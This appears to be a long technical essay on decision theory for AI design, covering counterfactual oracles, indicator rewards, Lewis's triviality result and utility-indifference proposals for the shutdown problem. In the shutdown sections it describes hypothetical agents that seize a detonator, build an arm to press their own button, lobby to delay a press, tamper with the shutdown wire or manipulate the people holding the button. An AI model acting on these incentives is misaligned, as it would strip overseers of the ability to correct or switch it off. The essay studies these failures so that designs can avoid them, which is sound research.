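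James Joyce's version changes the probabilities themselves. For each possible world, it asks what the world would be like if the agent did A, and moves that world's probability there, dividing it among several worlds if more than one could result. Philosophers call this imaging. If P^A is the new set of probabilities, then

U(A) = Σ P^A(w) × V(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w. Gallow shows that the versions by Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce give the same values when there is a fact about what each act would lead to and the agent has no special evidence about the future, such as a reliable tip about how a coin will land.

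Like Savage's theory, causal decision theory has a foundation in preferences. Armendt adapted it from Fishburn's 1973 theory of preferences between act-event pairs, slightly changing the mathematics and giving it a new interpretation. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Armendt rejected Luce and Krantz's theory as a starting point because of its combined acts, which also troubled Fishburn. Joyce later proved a more general theorem that supports either the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

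### The dispute about acts

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the theories disagree. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calculates the values for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Learning that the player took only the opaque box gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while learning that the player took both gives $11,000. Causal decision theory compares the options differently because the contents are already fixed and the choice can't change them. If q is the probability that the million is there, it values taking one box at q × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000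 more, whatever q is.

People who take one box usually end up richer, and some philosophers think this refutes the causal theory. Its defenders reply that the game rewards irrational people, and that everyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

Kment discusses another case, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which the causal theory does badly. A person is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything, and must choose whether to raise an arm. Raising it pays $10 if the past and the laws rule out raising it, and loses $1 if they don't. Not raising it pays $1 if they rule it out, and loses $10 if they don't. Raising the arm is better by $9 either way, so the causal theory recommends it. But anyone who raises the arm loses $1, because the past and the laws didn't rule it out, while anyone who keeps it down gains $1, because they did.

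Kment therefore proposes that the agent evaluate each act evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine what it does, and causally on the assumption that they don't. The agent would then average the two results, weighting each by the probability it assigns to the corresponding assumption.

An indicator reward is compatible with any of these theories. The product identity requires only a probability for each world, which can be Jeffrey's P(w | a) or Joyce's P^a(w). Either way, multiplying by I_E removes the worlds outside E and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. The agent's decision theory determines how the act affects those weights, but E always functions as evidence, even for an agent that follows causal decision theory.

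### Erasures in a crisis week

This matters when the erasures are not random. Suppose people ask an oracle every week for the price of a bond. If nobody reads the answer, the price is 40 in a crisis week and 90 in a calm one. One week in ten is a crisis, and the oracle has to answer before it can tell which kind it is. The operators are nervous about using the oracle in a crisis, so they erase 20% of answers in crisis weeks and 1% in calm weeks.

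Of 1,000 weeks, 100 are crisis weeks, and 20 of those have erasures. The other 900 are calm, and 9 of those have erasures. With these numbers, the three readings of "given erasure" give different results.

| Reading | Weeks it draws on | Probability of a crisis | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| We learn that an erasure occurred | 29 with erasures | 69% | 55.5 |
| We suppose that somebody steps in and erases the answer | All 1,000 | 10% | 85 |
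| We take a week in which people read the answer and imagine that they hadn't | 971 without erasures | 8.2% | 85.9 |

Learning that an answer was erased raises the probability of a crisis from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%, because operators erase answers more often in a crisis. Supposing that we step in and erase an answer leaves the probability at 10%, because the erasure doesn't cause a crisis. In the last row, we already know that the operators didn't erase the answer, which is weak evidence of a calm week. We keep this evidence when we imagine the erasure.

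With an indicator reward, the oracle reports 55.5, for the same reason that the oracle in the power-cut example reported the price expected in a storm. In the 971 weeks when people read its answers, the forecast is too low by about 30 on average, even if reading them does not affect the price. The oracle has no better option under this reward, whichever decision theory it follows.

The last reading needs a rule for what stays the same in the imagined week. On the usual account of such suppositions, which Kment describes, we keep history as it was until just before the event, make the smallest change that brings the event about, and then work out what follows under the laws of nature. A calm week therefore stays calm when we suppose that somebody erased the answer. We don't infer that a crisis or some other reason must have led to the erasure, even though operators rarely erase answers in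 calm weeks.

Schwarz states that learning and supposing give a result the same probability exactly when learning that the event occurred wouldn't change the result's probability on the supposition that somebody brought the event about. The crisis example fails this condition because news of an erasure raises that probability from 10% to 69%.

A random device that is independent of the crisis satisfies this condition. Suppose the device erases 1% of the answers in both crisis weeks and other weeks. Then 1,000 weeks include 10 with erasures, one of them a crisis, and 990 without, 99 of them crises. On all three readings, the probability of a crisis is 10% and the expected price is 85. The designers of a counterfactual oracle therefore don't need to choose a reading, as long as the device shares no cause with the quantity they ask about.

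If the erasures can't be random, adjusting the scores can sometimes correct for this. Suppose the scoring system multiplies each score by the inverse of the erasure rate, which is 5 in a crisis week and 100 in a calm one. The 20 crisis weeks then count as 100 and the 9 calm weeks as 900, so the oracle's best answer is 85 again. This replaces conditioning on erasure with Lewis's kind of average, in which each hypothesis about the week keeps its original probability. But the designers have to know the erasure rates and, unlike with a random device, be able to tell afterwards which kind of week it was. If the operators' decisions also depended on a rumour that nobody recorded, the correction would miss it.

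### Why "if E, then X" is not an ordinary event

David Lewis proved in 1976 that we cannot, in general, avoid these complications by treating "if the answer is erased, there is a crisis" as an event with a probability of 69%, which an agent could use like any other event.

Suppose there were an event C whose probability always equalled the probability of a crisis given erasure, even after we learned something new.

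1. If we learned that the week was a crisis, the probability of a crisis given erasure would be 1, so C would have a probability of 1.
2. If we learned that the week was calm, the probability of a crisis given erasure would be 0, so C would have a probability of 0.
3. The present probability of C is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probabilities of a crisis and a calm week. This is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

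But C was supposed to have a probability of 0.69. The same argument works for any E and X, as long as X could be true or false when E occurs. P(X | E) would have to equal P(X), so events like C could exist only if E were never evidence for or against X, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result.

The philosopher Alan Hájek later found an obstacle, which the earlier example of two fair coins illustrates. Every event in that example has a probability of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so no event has a probability of 1/3, which is the probability that both coins land heads given that at least one does.

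We could define "if E, then X" as the event that E does not occur or X is true, which logicians call the material conditional. This is an ordinary event, but it has the wrong probability. In the crisis example, it is true in the 971 weeks without erasures and in the 20 crisis weeks with them, so its probability is 99.1%.

De Finetti's three-valued logic gives the right figure by treating the conditional as void when E does not occur, like a called-off bet. The conditional's probability is then the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. Schwarz says in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that Lewis sketched a similar idea in a textbook that he abandoned years before proving the triviality result. In Lewis's version, a conditional presupposes that its "if" clause is true, and we work out its probability on that presupposition. Schwarz argues that both proposals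 escape the triviality result because its proof relies on the usual rules of probability, and the proposals' "probabilities" don't obey all of them.

Combining conditionals with "and" then becomes difficult. In "if there is an erasure, the price is low, and if there isn't, the price is high", one half is always void, so the whole sentence can never be true if "and" requires both halves to be true. Suppose we instead ignore the void half. Joining "if there is an erasure, there is a crisis" to a sentence that is true in every world ought to make no difference, but it then turns the conditional into a material conditional and raises its probability from 69% to 99.1%.

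An indicator reward has an ordinary value in every world, so its expected value follows the usual rules and requires no conditional event. For example, a ticket that pays 1 if an erasure and a crisis both occur has an expected value of 0.02. Dividing by 0.029, the probability of an erasure, gives 69%. This is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities and need not be the probability of an event.

Gibbard and Harper's formula does give probabilities to conditionals. Lewis's proof doesn't rule this out, because these are probabilities of what would happen, not conditional probabilities. "If somebody erased the answer, there would be a crisis" is true in exactly the crisis weeks, so it is an ordinary event with probability 10%. Since about 2010, several philosophers have offered similar proofs against equating the probability of such a conditional with the probability of its result under the matching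 supposition. Schwarz argued in a 2018 paper that none succeeds.

### Conditional prospects

Bradley keeps conditionals as things an agent can believe and desire, but accepts that they don't behave like events. In this theory, the degree of belief in "if E, then X" is P(X | E). The usual rules of probability hold for ordinary propositions but not for conditionals, which follow a weaker logic than events do. Bradley thinks the evidence of how people reason with conditionals justifies this.

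The desirability of "if E, then h" is the gain from h in E multiplied by the probability of E, as described earlier. Conditionals about events that exclude each other can then be added together. In the earlier example, E had a probability of 0.4 and an average desirability of 6, which h would raise to 8. Bradley's scale gives a desirability of zero to learning nothing, so "not E", with a probability of 0.6, must have an average desirability of −4. Now suppose that g would raise the desirability of "not E" to −1. The two conditionals are worth

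0.4 × (8 − 6) = 0.8 and 0.6 × (−1 + 4) = 1.8,

which makes 2.6 together. We get the same total from the ordinary expected utility of a plan that leads to h if E occurs and to g if it doesn't, which is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−1) = 2.6.

A pair of conditionals like this is an act in Savage's sense, because it specifies what will happen in each case. Savage's formula applies to acts described by conditionals, and Jeffrey's applies to plain propositions. Both follow from Bradley's axioms, so Bradley concludes that the two theories are not rivals. An indicator reward has the form of such a pair, and its second conditional has the same value whatever the agent does.

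### A twin of the actual world

AI designers can also represent the supposition in a causal model, a model of what influences what. Everitt and colleagues draw such models as causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for influence. For an ordinary oracle whose answers people read, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another runs from the state of the world to the oracle's reward. The oracle can therefore increase its reward by giving answers that change the world.

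A counterfactual oracle can be modeled with a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. The diagram contains one copy of the actual world, where people read the oracle's answer and it affects what happens, and a second copy where nobody reads it. The reward is based on comparing the answer with what happens in the second copy. The oracle still influences the actual world, but no arrow leads from there to its reward, so it has no incentive to use that influence.

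This corresponds to imagining a world that differs only in the erasure. In the bond example, whatever causes a crisis would affect both copies, so a crisis would occur in both or neither. An oracle with this objective would report 85 even if the operators' real erasures mostly happened in crises.

The diagram defines an objective but doesn't supply the data needed to calculate it. In any week, people either read the answer or don't, so one of the two copies is always unobservable. To reward the oracle after a week in which people read its answer, designers would have to calculate what the price would have been if nobody had read it, which requires an accurate causal model of the readers and the market. According to Everitt and colleagues, an accurate diagram should have a path of arrows from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second, and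 it must not imply that variables are independent when they remain correlated in reality. If the designers left out a way an unread answer could affect the world, such as a leak, the diagram would show no incentive to manipulate even though one existed.

With real random erasures, the designers don't need to know how readers or markets behave, because they wait for an erased episode and observe the price. They still need to be right about the device, the secrecy and the scoring system, but they can check these directly.

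### Erasure in a planning model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the system's planning. The design uses two models. The first describes the real situation, in which the system displays answers on a screen and records what follows. From this record, the system learns to predict the next state of the world from the present state and what is on the screen. The second model, used for planning, relies on the same learned predictions, with the one change that people always see a blank screen.

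No indicator is needed because the planning model contains no worlds with readers. The blank screen is a supposed intervention, so the system doesn't have to infer why the screen is blank.

The design requires the learned predictions to be good enough by a standard that suits the application. A perfect learner would eventually match the real world exactly, but the paper considers this generally impossible outside toy examples. The blank screen makes good predictions harder to learn, because the record contains no blank screens.

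In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, one fictional company makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6o if people see the forecast o. A system with a long record of published forecasts could learn this formula perfectly and still have to guess the profit when nobody sees a forecast. If it treats an unseen forecast as a forecast of zero, it predicts 4.2 instead of 6. If it assumes that people will behave as they did after its last forecast, the error grows with each round. After publishing 6 and observing 7.8, it would publish 7.8, then 8.88, and gradually approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

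The paper suggests that better evidence comes from occasions when people asked about something else and received an answer that told them nothing about the present question. Those occasions can stand in for a blank screen, provided that the unrelated answer is uninformative and the people who ask unrelated questions are in similar situations. For example, a forecast of oil prices would be a poor substitute for a blank screen if the question were about an airline's profits.

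Some blank screens might also appear in the record by accident, and could mislead the system. If the only examples came from network failures during crises, and the record didn't show the crises, the system would learn that low bond prices follow blank screens. Its model, which was supposed to describe an intervention, would then reproduce the evidential figure of 55.5. The paper describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a special type of exploration, in which a system tries an action partly to learn its effects. A few random erasures would supply the missing examples, but a few answers would be lost.

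### Prediction without a reward

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers Paul Christiano's question about whether a counterfactual oracle needs a reward. The oracle can instead be a system that learns to continue a sequence of past observations and its own past predictions. Whenever an erasure happens, a special message, e, also appears in the sequence. To get a counterfactual forecast, people ask for the most likely next observation given the history so far, followed by e.

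If h is the history, p the prediction and x the next observation, the design requires

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

for every pair of predictions p and p′. In words, once an erasure has happened, the prediction makes no difference to what comes next. This is the same secrecy condition that the reward-based oracle needs.

Without the message, the system would have to find a prediction that was still right after people had read it. Armstrong points out that we often don't know where such a prediction lies, and there may be several, as in the bank run. With the message, the forecast is simply what would have been observed if nobody had seen it. Comparing the system's forecasts with and without the message also gives an estimate of how much its predictions influence events. For the company above, the two forecasts are 6 and 10.5.

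The message is evidence, so the system learns whatever usually accompanies it. If operators erased answers mainly in crises, it would predict a price of 55.5 after the message, just as the reward-based oracle would. So, like that oracle, it needs enough random erasures to learn from. If real erasures never happened, its interpretation of the message would be a guess, much like the planning system's prediction of the effect of a blank screen. Its advantage is that it needs no reward to maximise.

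Armstrong also describes a version with no message, for a system that has a causal model. The system chooses the prediction that fits best given that the erasure happens, so the result depends on how accurate the model is.

The same idea extends to systems that act as well as predict. Designers choose a variable b that the system shouldn't use as a route to a higher score, such as whether people press a shutdown button, and a default action d. The system then evaluates each action a by

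Σ P(b | d) × E[score | b, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values of b. The action affects the score, but b keeps the probabilities it would have under the default.

Suppose people press the button 10% of the time if the system takes the default action, which scores 5 whether they press it or not. Another action makes them press it 80% of the time, and scores 10 if they do and 4 if they don't. Its ordinary expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so an ordinary agent would choose it. Using the default probabilities instead gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the system takes the default action. For this calculation, the system needs enough data to estimate how people behave under the default action. Every value of b that is possible under the default must also be possible under the other actions, since otherwise one of the conditional averages would be undefined.

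## Conditioning on an event the agent can influence

Random erasure suits an oracle because a sealed device can trigger it without any input from the oracle. But agents can influence many other events that designers care about. For example, whether people press a shutdown button depends on what the agent has been doing, and an agent that can act in the world might guard the button, break it or press it. If we reward such an agent only when nobody presses the button, it has a reason to change the probability of a press. Designers have tried to remove that reason by giving the agent extra reward to make up the difference between the two outcomes.

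### Armstrong's correction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who will blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. This gives little protection, because an intelligent system would first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion. The AI would then gain nothing by seizing the detonator, and doing so would complicate its plans.

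The designers choose a random event X, such as the result of a quantum measurement, and connect the explosives so that X almost always sets them off. Now take all the worlds that share the same history up to the moment when X does or doesn't occur. Let U(E₁) be the average utility of those in which X occurs and U(E₀) the average utility of those in which it doesn't. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, in worlds without X. In worlds with X it is

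v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose the average is 2 with an explosion and 50 without one. The AI then receives an extra 48 in every world with an explosion, so its average is 50 either way. This method, called compensated utility, works like the football ticket that refunded its own price. The designers can apply it without understanding u. Armstrong proves that, until X is settled, the AI's decisions don't depend on the probability of X.

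Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant whatever the AI learns, and because the AI can't discover in advance that X is certain. If the AI did discover this, U(E₀) would be an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the correction to an event the agent can influence. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a final action. The designers want the agent to maximise a normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, if somebody does.

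Simply joining the two functions doesn't work. Suppose normal operation is worth 20, shutting down is worth 5, and a press has a probability of 1/2. The agent expects 12.5 if it leaves the button alone, but 19 if it gives up 1 unit of utility to make a press impossible. If shutting down were worth 100, the agent would try to cause a press, perhaps by doing something alarming enough to make people press the button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when they must give up some utility to do so.

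A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how exact the balance has to be. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people are due to press a button that means they no longer want petrol cars, which from then on earn −2. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied what an electric car earned after the press. At 1.5 or less, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 or more, it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the values tested, the lobbying stopped only at 2, because the agent then earned as much per car after the press as before.

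Designers can't set this balance in advance, because the agent's prospects change. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has much more to lose by shutting down. They therefore let the agent's own expectations determine the correction. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

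We can work out what this agent maximises in three steps.

1. If there is no press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a].
2. If there is a press, its expected utility is E[U_S | press; a] + f(a). The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a] again.
3. Since both cases have the same expected utility, so does any weighted average of them. The probability of a press therefore drops out, and E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

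After a press, the agent shuts down, because f(a) depends only on its first action and can't affect the choice of its final one. Before that, it maximises the conditional expected utility of U_N given no press. An indicator reward would multiply this quantity by the probability of no press, as the product identity shows, and the compensation removes that factor. For a given value of E[U_N | no press; a], the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely.

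But the agent can also change the conditional average itself, by choosing which worlds contain a press.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to see a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to it and tails 0. It can watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that will press the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose nobody else will press the button.

If the agent watches, its expected utility given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin lands heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't change the probability of tails.

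The agent has no false beliefs about the coin. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction gives it what it would have expected without a press. Because the arm presses the button on tails, no press means the coin landed heads, so this expectation is the value of heads. The agent therefore receives 10 for winning and an average of 10 for losing.

A plain indicator reward equals U_N if there is no press and zero otherwise. Heads still gives 10, but tails now gives zero, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The following table shows what happens if we vary the value of tails.

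| Value of tails | Watch (either objective) | Build the arm, compensated utility | Build the arm, indicator reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| −4 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The arm removes the tails worlds from both calculations, so the value of tails doesn't affect the last two columns. Compensated utility gives the remaining worlds all the weight, so the agent builds the arm whenever tails is worse than heads. The indicator reward leaves those worlds with their original probability of one half, so the agent builds the arm only if tails is worse than zero, which depends on where the designers put the zero point.

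The difference is larger when there are more possible results. Suppose the roll of a die is worth the number it shows, which is 3.5 on average. An agent with compensated utility would arrange a button press for every result except a six, and would value the roll at 6. An agent with an indicator reward would leave the button alone, because every result is worth more than zero. If we subtracted 4 from each result, the indicator-reward agent would arrange a press after a one, two or three, while the compensated-utility agent would still arrange one for everything except a six.

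Soares and colleagues describe the compensated agent as "managing the news", like the person who gave up cigarettes to avoid a sign of a harmful gene. But causal decision theory would not help here, because building the arm causes a press after tails, and an agent that considers only the effects of its actions would still build it. The problem is in the objective, which treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin.

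The same incentive gives the agent a reason to dismantle anything that will press the button when the coin lands heads. More worryingly, if people tend to shut the agent down after events it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people. An agent that can't reach its own button could also commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button.

### Improbability drives

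The arm works no matter how unlikely the good result is. An agent could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the button isn't pressed, the ticket must have won, so an agent that conditions on no press values the ticket at the full prize. Researchers call this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. An indicator reward doesn't have this effect, because the agent still weights a win by its true probability.

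Fixing the probability of a press doesn't solve the problem. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* describes an agent that always weights its normal utility given no press at 0.75 and its other utility given a press at 0.25. When an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent arranges to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as if the chance of a collision had fallen to 25%.

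The rule at the end of the previous section has this flaw too, because it also combines fixed probabilities with conditional averages. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* applies the same idea to an AI that could rewrite the program that determines its reward. Suppose people press the button 10% of the time by default, whatever the coin shows, and the arm would take over the button completely. Under the default probabilities, watching the coin is worth 5, but building the arm is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

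We could instead require the fixed probability to match the action that the agent ends up taking. Arbital shows that this may be impossible. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, it does best to press if the asteroid hits. But that makes the chance of a press 99%. If the agent assumes 99%, it does best to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the chance 1%. If it assumes 1%, it switches back to pressing if the asteroid hits, and the cycle repeats forever.

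An independent random event, such as the one in Armstrong's original proposal, does block the drive. Suppose the shutdown signal travels along a wire that randomly fails one time in a thousand. If somebody presses and the wire works, the agent shuts down and is compensated with the utility it would have expected after a press with a failed wire. The lottery device presses only when the ticket has lost, so a press with a failed wire happens only in worlds where the ticket has lost. The compensation for losing is therefore the value of a losing ticket. In the coin example, the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

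This works because the wire's failure gives no information about the lottery or the coin, whereas the absence of a press did. If the agent can tamper with the wire, the drive returns. The agent can ensure that a press always happens and cut the wire only if the ticket wins. A press combined with a failed wire then implies a winning ticket, so the agent receives the value of the prize whether it wins or loses. Even with a tamper-proof wire, the agent acts as if the signal will never get through, which affects the bets it will accept.

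### Replacing the event

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two ways to replace an event the agent controls with events it doesn't. Their example is again the concert robot, which gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks.

In the "policy counterfactual", the reward depends on what would have happened if the robot had followed some default policy, such as always asking for identification. With that default, serving a drink earns 1 if the person would have had a wristband and loses 1 otherwise. Only adults would have had one, so the reward now depends on the person's age, which the robot can't change. In general, the designers calculate the probability of the event under the default policy for each possible starting state, then average these probabilities, weighted by the agent's current beliefs about which state it started in. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the resulting event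 is always unriggable.

Extra wristbands now earn the robot nothing and might lead to a fine, so it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. Someone who looks like an adult is one with probability 2/3, so serving that person has an expected reward of about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The robot uses the default policy only to define the reward. Following that policy would be a poor choice, since the robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification.

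The drawback is that people can no longer use the original event to control the agent. Suppose the event is someone pressing a shutdown button and the default policy is to do nothing. People would have no reason to shut down an idle machine. If they press the button because the real agent is causing damage, the press doesn't count, since it would not have happened under the default policy. The method also relies on a world model accurate enough to predict what would have happened under that policy.

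The "causal counterfactual" keeps this control. It uses two unriggable events. One can happen only if the original event does, and the other only if it doesn't. For the robot, these are "staff checked this person and found an adult" and "staff checked this person and found a teenager". The robot earns 1 for serving a drink in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and gets nothing for drinks if there was no check.

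At the bar, the robot often doesn't know whether staff checked a person, but it can see whether the person has a wristband. If they do, staff can't have checked them and found a teenager, because staff would have removed the wristband, so serving can only help. If the robot gave the wristband to someone who looked like an adult, the expected reward for serving that person is small but positive (2/299). If the person has no wristband, serving can only hurt. The robot therefore decides whether to serve someone based on whether they actually have a wristband. At the entrance, it has no reason to give out extra wristbands, because this can't make either kind of check more likely.

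The designers of a shutdown button could install one random device that occasionally presses the button and another that occasionally disconnects it. If the agent couldn't tell a random press from a human one, it would have to obey both kinds of press.

This method requires at least one of the two events to remain possible whatever the agent learns. If the robot heard that the staff had gone home without checking anyone, it would have nothing to gain or lose by serving drinks. The events must also be independent of the rewards attached to them. Drinks count only when staff check, which happens for one person in 100, so the robot earns nothing from the bar for the other 99.

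### Compensation from the agent's current position

Another fix keeps the compensation but changes when the agent calculates it. In the coin example, the agent received the value of heads even after the coin landed tails, because the compensation used its expectations from before the toss. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "corrective reward" for agents that switch from one reward function to another at a set time. Just after the switch, the agent receives what it could still have expected under the old reward function, minus what it now expects under the new one.

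If the concert robot switches rewards between the entrance and the bar, each wristband that is about to earn it 1 at the bar lowers its corrective reward by 1, so extra wristbands are worthless to it. By the time it reaches the bar it has already received the correction, so it serves the people who have wristbands as usual. One weakness is that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent would lose something by deleting the correction.

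Holtman uses the same principle for a button that people can press at any time. At the moment of the press, the agent receives

V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where V(R_N) is what it would earn from its current position if it kept its normal reward, and V(R_S) is what it would earn from there under the shutdown reward. If a coin has already landed tails, both terms take that into account. The arm in the coin example is then worth the same as watching, wherever the zero point is.

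Holtman tested this agent in the car factory, where each lobbying attempt could move the button press by between a fifth of a step and five steps. The agent never lobbied. It built petrol cars until people pressed the button at the usual time, then switched to electric ones.

Earlier corrections did worse in the same simulator. The factory agent can predict exactly when people will press. Just before that moment, "no press" has probability zero, so the correction from Soares and colleagues is undefined. Holtman had the simulator replace undefined values with zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. With a version that dropped the conditions but still looked back one step, the agent lobbied for an earlier press when lobbying was powerful. That version counted the nine petrol cars from the last step at 2 each under the old reward and −2 each under the new one, and the difference gave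 the agent an undeserved bonus of 36.

Holtman also simulated the arm, which pressed the button after the agent lost a gamble. In a step, the agent could either make 10 cars or gamble, making 20 if it won and none if it lost. An agent with one of the earlier corrections gambled even when it had only a 30% chance of winning, which yields 6 cars on average, but an agent with no correction did not gamble at those odds.

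An agent that is indifferent to whether its button is pressed still has no reason to protect the button, so a small side effect can lead the agent to press or disable it. When pressing or disabling the button reduced that step's car production by 1%, Holtman's agent left it alone. When doing so raised production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. Holtman therefore recommends making the button physically hard to tamper with. He also mentions a later result in which an agent that met all the formal requirements still did some lobbying for other reasons.

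The subtraction also causes a problem that Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. V(R_S) is calculated for an imagined agent that has only the shutdown reward in its memory, whereas the real agent has the full combined reward. The worse the imagined agent does, the more compensation the real one receives. In one simulation, the agent built a mechanism that would delay the production of electric cars if it detected only the shutdown reward in the agent's memory. The mechanism never interfered with real production, but it lowered V(R_S), and the agent then lobbied for an early button press to receive the extra compensation sooner. Holtman fixed this by giving the imagined agent the same memory as the real one, so that no mechanism could distinguish them.

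Holtman's proofs also assume that the agent will preserve its reward function, but in the simulations it gave up its correction when offered a large enough bribe of petrol cars. Commenters on a 2024 forum post, *A shutdown problem proposal*, disagree about whether the agent would also build successors that nobody can shut down. This is part of a wider question about how much the agent cares about what happens after its shutdown button is pressed.

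### Supposing that nobody presses

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news. The agent would suppose that an outside intervention had set the button to "not pressed", written do(no press), instead of conditioning on the absence of a press. This supposition cuts every causal link into the button, including the one from the arm. The absence of a press then carries no information about the coin, so E[U_N | do(no press); arm] is 5, the same as for watching.

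However, how the agent uses this supposition also matters. A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* recalls an earlier formula that pays the agent

- U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if there is no press, and
- U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if there is one.

Suppose shutting down is always worth 0. If the agent watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds the arm, it receives 10 after heads. After tails it shuts down and receives E[U_N | do(no press)], which is 5, because this average still includes the worlds where the coin lands heads. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the agent builds it.

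The formula prevents the improbability drive. A ticket with a one in a million chance of a prize worth 1,000,000 has an expected value of 1. If a device presses the button after a loss, the ticket is worth about 2 under this formula, compared with 1,000,000 under the original correction. But the agent still has a reason to arrange a press after any result worse than average. To remove that reason, the compensation must depend on how the coin landed, as Holtman's does.

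The following table compares the value of watching with the value of building the arm under each objective.

| Objective | Tails worth 0: watch, arm | Tails worth −4: watch, arm |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator reward | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Compensation conditional on no press | 5, 10 | 3, 10 |
| Compensation from do(no press), averaged over the coin | 5, 7.5 | 3, 6.5 |
| Compensation from the agent's position at the press | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
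| Maximising E[U_N given do(no press)] directly | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

*A shutdown problem proposal* uses the objective in the last row and adds no compensation. It divides the agent into two parts. One maximises the normal utility on the supposition that the button isn't pressed, and the other maximises the shutdown utility on the supposition that it is. The system takes a default action unless both parts agree on something else. Neither part has a reason to build the arm, because each acts as if nothing could affect the button. Both also want the system to read the button accurately, since each expects the reading to favour it.

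Commenters on the post objected that each part might try to get rid of the other and its veto, or threaten to block everything unless it got a larger share. They also objected that the part that expects a shutdown might veto investments that pay off only later, although someone replied that this depends on how the designers write the shutdown utility. Another objection was that both parts would bet as if the button's state didn't depend on whether people press it.

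That last objection applies however the designers use the supposition. In reality, the state of the button is closely related to what people are doing and how well things are going. An agent that ignores those links may act as if the actual world were extremely unlikely, and Arbital suggests this could make it misbehave. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* argues that it would be better to avoid causal counterfactuals, including those that designers simulate with a rare random event, but leaves open whether any method of utility indifference can avoid them.

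## What the agent will give up in the worlds without reward

Suppose a sealed random device determines whether E occurs, so the agent can't influence the outcome. An indicator reward then gives the agent no reason to interfere with the device, but also no reason to protect anything in the worlds where E doesn't occur.

Suppose an agent manages a company's money. Its reward is the profit in pounds multiplied by I_E, and E has a probability of 0.01. Someone offers it a bet that pays £1 if E occurs and costs £1,000,000 otherwise.

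| | E occurs (1%) | E fails (99%) | Expected profit | Expected indicator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −1,000,000 | −989,999.99 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent accepts, and would still accept if the possible loss were a billion pounds. An agent that maximised expected profit would risk no more than about a penny for the same prize. The agent with the indicator reward would also refuse the reverse bet, which costs a penny if E occurs and pays a million pounds otherwise.

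The agent knows that it will almost certainly lose the money. Its behaviour is an example of the effective disbelief described earlier.

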